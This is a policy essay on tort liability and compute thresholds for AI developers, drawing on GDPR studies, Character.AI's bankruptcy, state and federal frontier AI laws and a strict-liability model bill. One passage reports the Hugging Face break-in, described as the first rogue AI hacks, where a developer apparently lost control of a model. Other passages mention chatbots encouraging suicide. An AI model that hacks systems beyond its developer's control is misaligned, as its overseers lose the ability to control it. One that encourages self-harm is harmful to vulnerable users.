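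These effects are large, but the first version of the study covered only the first few months of the new law, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it. Also, if some money moved from European to American startups, the gap between them would grow by more than European investment fell.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied new products instead of funding in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, they found that about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half after GDPR took effect. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will become popular, so some of the missing apps would have been successes. They estimated that consumers' benefit from apps fell by about a third in the long run. Other changes in the market could explain part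 of the drop, because most apps were available both in Europe and elsewhere, which left the study without a good comparison group.

Together, the two studies are decent evidence that an ill-suited legal rule can keep small technology companies out of a market. But the GDPR applies to every company that handles Europeans' personal data, whether or not anyone suffers harm. A two-person company has to work out how to comply before it has customers, and regulators can fine a business up to 4% of its worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. The law also restricts the use of personal data, which many free apps relied on to sell advertising.

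Liability for harm doesn't require startups to file forms or get permission, and most will never injure anyone seriously enough to be sued. Before an accident, its costs come from insurance, legal advice and precautions. The GDPR studies are therefore better evidence for a16z's complaint about audits and paperwork than for its warning about lawsuits. But a startup that doesn't know what a jury would consider reasonable care may overspend on lawyers, much as small companies did when they were unsure what the GDPR required.

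### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Critics of liability could cite Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after agreeing to settle several families' suits. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company attributed its failure to high development costs.

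The accounts support the second explanation. Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million that January, and it didn't launch advertising in the app until mid-2025. The company was already losing large sums when Garcia sued it in October 2024.

Character.ai's finances improved while it was being sued. By August 2026 its monthly revenue had reached $5.3 million, almost half of it from advertising, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). But it was still losing $8–9 million a month. From January to August it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay and benefits, or about $9.5 million a month. That was about $4 million more than its revenue in its best month, so it would have lost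 money even without legal bills. The company accepted this in its court filings, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026).

Lawsuits may still have hastened the bankruptcy. Many AI companies survive years of losses because investors keep funding them, but according to Rijo's summary of the chief executive's sworn declaration, lawsuits and regulators scared investors away from this one. The company also barred under-18s from open-ended chat, and presumably lost users as a result. Both effects are hard to measure, because investors had other reasons to avoid a company that earned so little, and the lawsuits were only one of several pressures behind the ban.

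The direct cost of the settlements is also unclear. *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026) reports that insurers reimbursed some of it. Character.AI still had $59.4 million in the bank when it filed, enough to cover about seven months of losses, so it had not simply run out of cash after paying the families. It may have filed early because it feared further claims, or because its managers wanted to sell the business while it still had value.

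The company had also lost its founders, who returned to Google with dozens of colleagues in 2024 in a deal worth $2.7 billion (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The first suit came weeks later, so the suit's effects are almost impossible to separate from those of losing the people who built the product.

The product stayed on the market after the bankruptcy. In December, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app, brand and models with a bid of more than $32 million, and it plans to keep the service running, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. The market for such products has also grown despite the suits. AI companion apps earned $150 million from mobile users in the first quarter of 2026, more than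 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

Lovo, a startup that generated voices with AI, filed to liquidate in May 2026 while voice actors were suing it (Sullivan 2026, *AI Voice Co. Files Ch. 7 Amid Actors' Copyright Suit*). Without Lovo's accounts, the timing is no better evidence for the chilling argument than Character.AI's was.

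### Startup numbers in 2025 and 2026

Investors as a group are still funding AI companies. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* counted about 1,950 newly funded AI companies in the United States in 2025. Crunchbase, which tracks startup funding, reported that investors put about $300 billion into startups worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, roughly 80% of it into AI.

The funding total is a poor measure of entry because OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo raised $188 billion of it. The number of newly funded companies is a better measure, but it leaves out people who decided not to start one. Enthusiasm for AI is also so strong that liability could have discouraged hundreds of startups without causing a visible fall in that number.

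A future decline would not prove critics of liability right either, since a fall in share prices or a rise in computing costs could also cause one. Congress has not yet changed the law, so there is no clear date for a before-and-after comparison. Investors may also have already allowed for the possibility that courts will hold developers liable.

Comparing different kinds of AI startup would be more informative. The May 2025 ruling in Garcia's case should have worried investors in companion and mental-health chatbots much more than investors in coding tools. If funding for new companion startups and new coding startups had followed similar trends before the ruling, and companion funding then fell behind, that would be some evidence that the ruling discouraged investment. Researchers would still have to separate the ruling's effect from the effects of the bad publicity and the unusually strong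 demand for coding tools.

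## Can a compute threshold aim liability at frontier developers alone?

A compute threshold could limit liability to frontier developers for now, but not for long on its own. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in most American frontier laws, costs roughly $60–140 million in computing, and few startups spend that much on one model. But the price is falling, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. A strict-liability law would depend less on the threshold if it covered only catastrophic harm and applied to everything a large developer makes.

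### Counting a training run

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, and each multiplication or addition is one operation, or FLOP. The training data is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is therefore about

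C = 6ND.

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the calculation.

Developers can also work out the total from the hardware. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In practice it is often idle while data reaches it, so a developer might get 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second from each chip. At that speed, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days and, at $2 per chip-hour, would cost $139 million.

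The B200, a later Nvidia chip, is more than twice as fast. It is even faster with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for training. The table is based on assumed rents and on the assumption that developers get 40% of each chip's theoretical speed. Large customers may pay lower rents.

| Chip and number format | Useful operations per second | Chip-hours for 10^26 | Rent per hour | Cost |
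|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4 × 10^14 | 69 million | $2 | $139 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 9 × 10^14 | 31 million | $4 | $123 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^15 | 15 million | $4 | $62 million |

The laws count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training reaches the threshold for half the money. These figures cover only the training run, and staff, data and failed experiments can easily cost more.

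A harder problem is deciding which computation to count toward a model's total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that there is no standard accounting method and that it is unresolved which activities to count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. The developer then improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and learns from its successes. If it generates 200 trillion tokens of attempts, at two operations per parameter per token, that adds 8 × 10^25 operations. Counting them would bring the total to 1.04 × 10^26, above the threshold.

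Developers rarely publish these totals, so counting the models above the line depends on outside estimates. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to cross the line, in February 2025. It cites the research group Epoch AI, which projects that roughly 30 notable models will be above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies will be smaller, because one company can release several such models. The six developers in the White House's voluntary safety accord give a rough idea of how many American companies are at the frontier today. If the projection is right, a line meant for a handful of companies could cover dozens by the end of the decade.

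### The size tests in five laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first government measure in force to use a compute threshold, according to LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. President Trump revoked the order, but state laws kept its threshold of 10^26 operations. No model on the market had reached that figure when Biden's officials chose it as a guess at how much compute the next generation would use. The Center for Data Innovation says the figure has no strong technical basis.

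| Law | Computation test | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Enacted 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | As in California, since amendments in March 2026 | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Enacted 2026 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | None | In force |
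| Federal FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | Stricter duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and stricter still above $5 billion and $10 billion | Introduced July 2026 |

The three state laws share a design. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page gives SB 53's definition of a "frontier developer" as anyone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The wording helps startups that adapt someone else's model. A company that spends $50,000 adjusting a huge open-weight model has not itself used 10^26 operations, so it should not count as a frontier developer.

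The revenue test was a late addition to California's law. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed a threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. New York's RAISE Act originally covered only distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate large ones, and models whose training computation cost more than $100 million. The March 2026 amendments removed both the cost floor and the coverage of distilled models. The cost floor would have become more useful as computing got cheaper, because at the lowest price in the first table, training a 10^26 model would cost less than $100 million.

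The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American ones. Crossing an American threshold is conclusive, but a developer that crosses the EU's can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duties. Any developer above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about serious incidents. Large developers would also have to follow a published safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large ones would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body. An earlier draft had a revenue threshold even for the lowest level, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill has none there, so a company with no sales would still have to file reports.

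Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". That is true of its heavier duties, but the lowest level of duties isn't limited to those companies and will gradually cover more of the industry unless someone raises the threshold.

### Duties owed to the government

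None of these laws makes a developer compensate the people its models harm. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California, only the attorney general can sue over a breach of these duties, for up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could cost a developer $365 million, payable to the government.

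Legislators left this gap deliberately. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, those in several states turned to transparency bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that these bills dropped SB 1047's liability for developers, one of its most controversial parts. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, says that California dropped liability provisions from its final text after lobbying by the technology industry.

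The laws may still help a victim indirectly. Courts treat a breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that ignored its own published framework would be easier to sue. A victim of a smaller developer would not have that evidence. The size test could therefore affect who pays damages, even though the laws contain no provisions on damages.

The Hugging Face break-in shows that a law's coverage can depend on more than the developer's size. OpenAI is far above California's compute and revenue thresholds, but Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said this was a mistake. The break-in did not cause enough harm to meet the state's reporting threshold. The FRONTIER Act would require a report whenever a developer lost control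 of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, states could probably still impose liability. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but it would preserve generally applicable laws, which include ordinary tort law. A liability law written only for frontier developers isn't generally applicable, but it should still survive because it doesn't regulate any of those three subjects.

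### A model bill for strict liability

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill published in July 2026 that any state could adopt, does attach liability to the 10^26 threshold. The institute also drafted the product liability bill discussed in the previous section. The Act declares that developing, training and releasing frontier models is an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, which would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

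Harm counts as catastrophic if it involves at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over 12 months across all of one developer's models. If a chatbot's medical advice killed two people a week, the deaths would reach the threshold in about a year. The infrastructure clause has no numerical minimum, so the power-grid disaster in the earlier example would qualify immediately. The bill would not help the hotel with the corrupted database, which would have to rely on negligence law.

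This makes more sense for deterrence than Illinois's SB 3444, which would do the reverse and remove developers' liability for harms of about the same size. But it also has an abrupt cutoff, because families would have to prove carelessness if there were 99 victims but not if there were 100.

The bill spreads liability along what it calls the chain of development. If one frontier developer trains a model and a second improves it, both are jointly and severally liable. The one that pays can recover a share from the other based on how much each contributed. A developer whose contribution was too remote is not in the chain.

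Releasing a model's weights makes a developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that occur within five years, including those caused by models that others derive from it. Because the catastrophe must be foreseeable, a developer could argue that nobody expected a stranger to combine its model with some later tool, an argument that strict liability normally avoids. The five-year limit, like the 18-year limit for small aircraft, ends the developer's exposure while copies are still in use.

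The bill would exempt deployers, resellers, cloud companies, universities and users, unless a frontier developer runs them or shares managers with them. They could still be sued under other laws. A company that builds on a frontier model would also be exempt, unless it is a frontier developer itself. Oddly, if a small startup stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model and the altered version helped someone cause a disaster, the original developer could be strictly liable, while the startup would be liable only if the victims could prove carelessness or some other wrong.

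The bill would stop developers from passing the liability on by contract, because it voids any term that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer for liability under the Act. This would protect the tutoring startup in the previous section from a clause that made it pay for the model's flaws. But those words also describe liability insurance, since an insurer promises to defend its customer and pay the damages. Read literally, the bill would make insurance against catastrophes unenforceable. The institute surely didn't intend this, and a court would probably try to avoid it, but a legislature should add an exception for insurers.

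The bill also does not require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of money, so it would do little to deter a developer too poor to pay damages. But a parent company that runs a developer's training or releases day to day also counts as a frontier developer, so it could not escape liability by putting its riskiest models in a subsidiary with no money. A passive investor would not be liable.

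### Whose computation counts

The institute's documents differ on whether the compute threshold applies to the model or the developer. Its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), says that the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Under the text of the bill, the developer must have carried out a training run that large, but the harmful model itself needs only to work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and to be capable of causing a catastrophe.

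The difference matters for small models. Suppose a frontier developer trains a large model and uses it to teach a much smaller one, whose training takes only 10^25 operations. If the small model causes a disaster, the developer is liable under the bill's text but not under the summary. The text is better, because the developer knows as much about the small model as about the large one and can test both equally well.

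The requirement of catastrophic harm also makes identifying a dangerous model nearly automatic, because a court would apply it after the harm. If a model has just caused 100 deaths, the court doesn't need to count its training operations to tell whether it was dangerous enough to regulate. The requirement therefore serves much of the same purpose as a compute threshold in other laws.

The compute threshold adds reassurance for small companies. A startup can check in advance that it has never trained a model using anywhere near 10^26 operations, and tell its investors that the law does not apply to it. This is valuable because juries are so hard to predict, but it is a reason to set the threshold by what startups can afford rather than by what makes a model dangerous.

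### The same abilities for less computation

A fixed number of operations becomes cheaper to reach every year. If the price of computation fell by 30% a year, the $139 million run would cost $23 million after five years, and the threshold would no longer separate giant companies from startups.

Better training methods cause the opposite problem, because they let a model below the threshold do what once required a model above it. CNAS (2024), a defence policy think tank, estimated that developers with limited hardware could match once-frontier models only two to three years later, provided that improvements in training methods remained widely available. A developer could then stay under 10^26 and still build a model with every ability that worried legislators when they chose that number. A fixed threshold can therefore end up catching companies that are no longer at the frontier while missing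 dangerous models.

Distillation makes this worse, because training a model to imitate a finished one takes a fraction of the computation used to train the original. The Center for Data Innovation lists several other techniques with a similar result, such as pruning (removing parts of a model that contribute little). The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an existing model, which should stop developers from splitting one long run into several short ones. But a distilled model is usually a new model trained on another's answers, and the bill is unclear about whether the larger model's computation counts.

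The model bill does include distillation in the chain of development, which creates a different difficulty. A rival can distil a model without permission by sending it millions of questions and training on the answers. If the copy caused a catastrophe, the victims could argue that the original developer was part of the chain. The developer would reply that its contribution was too remote. If it lost, it might be unable to recover anything from the rival, which could be abroad or too small to count as a frontier developer. Strict liability would at least give developers a reason to detect and block copying, but they cannot always succeed.

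A training threshold also misses computation done after training. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, so part of their ability comes from computation that the company or its customers pay for with each question. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that nearly every major AI regulation depended on the belief that larger initial training runs were the main source of progress, and that recent events had undermined that belief. The FRONTIER Act partly corrects for this shift by counting reinforcement learning, but no training threshold can count the computation used when a customer lets a model work on one problem for a week.

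### Harm from small models

Most of the injury suits so far concern conversations, and models below the frontier can also encourage suicide. Megan Garcia's claim would have been just as serious if her son's chatbot had used a hundredth of the computation. If a compute threshold decided who could be sued at all, many such families would have no claim. The threshold should therefore add strict liability above it without removing ordinary claims below it. The institute's bill does this by preserving negligence, product liability and every other existing claim.

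Small specialised models can also be dangerous. A program that designs proteins may use far less computation than a chatbot and still help someone make a toxin. The model bill excludes models built for a single well-defined task, so victims would have to prove negligence even if the toxin killed thousands. A reasonable case can be made for this exclusion, since many such programs come from universities and small companies, and victims could still sue for negligence. But the bill's reason for strict liability, that care cannot remove the danger, would also apply to some of these programs.

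Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models therefore applies more strongly to a regulation that ignores small models than to a liability law that leaves existing claims in place.

### Who bears the cost of an exemption

Even a perfectly set compute threshold would not keep the whole burden of liability on frontier developers, because they would charge their customers more. Most startups could easily afford the increase, which was about 0.4% of revenue in the previous section's example, but some in risky fields might lose access to the model.

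The cost is much more uneven among frontier developers. Suppose each new model is expected to cause $20 million of harm even with the best safeguards. Paying for that harm would take 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion from its model, but 10% for an entrant that earns $200 million from an equally dangerous one. A less popular model may do less harm, which would narrow the gap, but some dangers depend on what a model can do and hardly at all on how many people use it. A compute threshold does not protect startups that want to compete at the frontier.

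Developers just below the threshold would have an advantage over both, since they could sell to the same customers but would expect to pay for catastrophes only if they were careless. The difference in price would be too small for most customers to notice, but it would be larger for unusually dangerous uses, such as designing molecules. Customers with those uses might move to the developers with the weakest reason to be careful.

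### Staying just below the line

The best-known evidence on how companies respond to such thresholds comes from France, where many labour laws apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. These companies must, for example, set up a works council and follow stricter procedures for dismissals. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, found more than twice as many French manufacturers with 49 employees as with 50.

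They estimated from the size of this gap and the shortfall in larger companies that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. The rules did wider damage because productive companies stayed small and some people could not find work as a result. In total, the rules cost France about 3.4% of its output, mainly because wages did not fall enough to offset them. The loss would have been 1.3% with fully flexible wages. Small companies benefited because they faced less competition from larger ones.

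Later research by Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu suggests that some of these companies only looked small because they had under-reported their staff. This may be the more relevant finding for AI, because training operations are much harder to count than employees. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* warns that strict rules above a compute line would encourage developers to find creative ways of counting. It compares this to the rule that American banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to break large payments into smaller ones.

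A developer is more likely to hold back if its planned run is only slightly above the threshold. Suppose crossing the threshold adds $20 million in expected damages, and a developer is planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations. At the first price in the table, the last 10^25 operations cost $14 million, so the developer will cross only if they make the model worth at least $34 million more. Many would stop at 9.9 × 10^25. A developer planning 10^27 operations would have to give up nine-tenths of its training to avoid the same $20 million, so it would cross anyway.

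The French evidence therefore probably has little bearing on the largest AI companies, which are moving well beyond 10^26. It is more relevant to the companies behind them. Under the institute's bill, a developer's first training run above the threshold would bring strict liability for all of its models that could cause a catastrophe, including those already released. This would give a growing company a strong reason to delay the run, pay another company to do it, or distil a competitor's model.

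A lower threshold would cover more of these companies and create more of this avoidance. In October 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, and Sacks said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks invests in startups, but training costs give his complaint some support. At the prices in the table, a run of 10^25 operations costs between $6 million and $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. A revenue or spending test could still protect such companies, as it does in the state laws.

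### Who gets to move the line

Any compute threshold will go out of date, so someone must have the power to change it. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that governments use somewhat arbitrary thresholds in every field to keep rules proportionate, and that they should update them.

California has made it harder to update which developers its law covers. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Later amendments replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, which the legislature can ignore, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The first is due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists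 the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape it for years. More may soon depend on that choice, because the state has announced steps toward mandatory safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but never lower them. This protects startups as computing gets cheaper, but it does nothing about models that become dangerous with less training, and each increase would exempt more of them. The EU's approach is more sensible because it lets the European Commission change its threshold in response to more efficient methods and hardware.

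A harm may appear years after the training run, so a liability law would also need to specify whether to apply the threshold in force at training, at release or at the time of the accident. The release date seems fairest, because that is when the developer decides how much risk to take. Changes to the threshold under the FRONTIER Act would apply only to later obligations, and a liability law could adopt the same principle.

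### Revenue, whole companies and gradual rules

Revenue is much easier to check than computation, because companies already report it to tax authorities and auditors. A revenue test also makes sense for deciding which companies must do safety paperwork. A safety framework and a yearly audit cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so the law should spare companies that cannot spread the cost over many sales.

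That reasoning is weaker for liability, because what a company owes already depends on how much harm it does. Exempting companies with little revenue would also exempt many that are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay the damages they owed. Dismissing weak claims early would help small companies without a size test.

A revenue test can also miss a large and potentially dangerous developer. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion in 2025, though it had not sold a product. Under SB 53, it could train a model of any size without becoming a "large" developer. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on AI to address this, but a company must meet both the spending test and the revenue test, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion in three years and sold nothing would have only the lightest duties. Requiring either test instead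 of both would fix that, but the spending threshold would then need to be high enough to exclude companies that use AI without developing frontier models.

A broader alternative is to regulate the company as a whole. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to do this for the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, and pointed out that American law often takes this approach in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. A company-level test based on spending would cover a developer's small models, its distilled models and the agents it runs internally, so it would suit incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

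A test based on a company's total research spending is harder to avoid than a compute threshold, because a developer would have to cut its whole research budget to get below it. The developer could still try to split that budget among separate companies, so the law would have to count affiliates, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do. The test's main drawback is that spending is a poor measure of danger. A company might spend billions on AI for advertising and create no catastrophic risk. That company would face needless audits if a regulation used the test, but it would pay almost nothing under strict liability for catastrophes, so the test suits liability better than regulation.

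A legislature could also remove the cliff by phasing liability in. Suppose a developer that spends $100 million a year on AI owed nothing without proof of fault, one that spends $1 billion owed full damages regardless of fault, and the share rose evenly in between. Spending another $9 million a year would then raise a developer's share by one percentage point. If the expected harm was $20 million, this would add $200,000 to the developer's expected liability, which would give it little reason to stop growing.

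This smooth rule weakens deterrence in the middle of the range. In the example of the $10 billion disaster, a developer would reach the 50% share that makes any safeguards worth buying at $550 million of spending. It would reach the 87.5% share that makes the full safeguards worth buying only at $887.5 million. Negligence law would still give smaller developers some reason to take care, but the strict rule would add little to that incentive.

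Phasing liability in avoids this. A company that crossed the threshold could have a year or two to buy insurance and improve its safeguards before strict liability applied in full. It would have less reason to rush out a risky model during that period if the law applied full liability to any model still available afterward. The FRONTIER Act already gives a company 90 days after it becomes a large developer to publish a safety framework, though arranging catastrophe insurance would take much longer.

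Under a presumption like the European one, a developer above the threshold would be strictly liable unless it could show that its model was no more capable than others that had been widely available for years. This would release companies that crossed the threshold only because computing had become cheap, but a startup would have to pay for expert evidence about its model's capabilities. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. If that body published a list of the models that met its definition, a startup could check the list instead of hiring experts.
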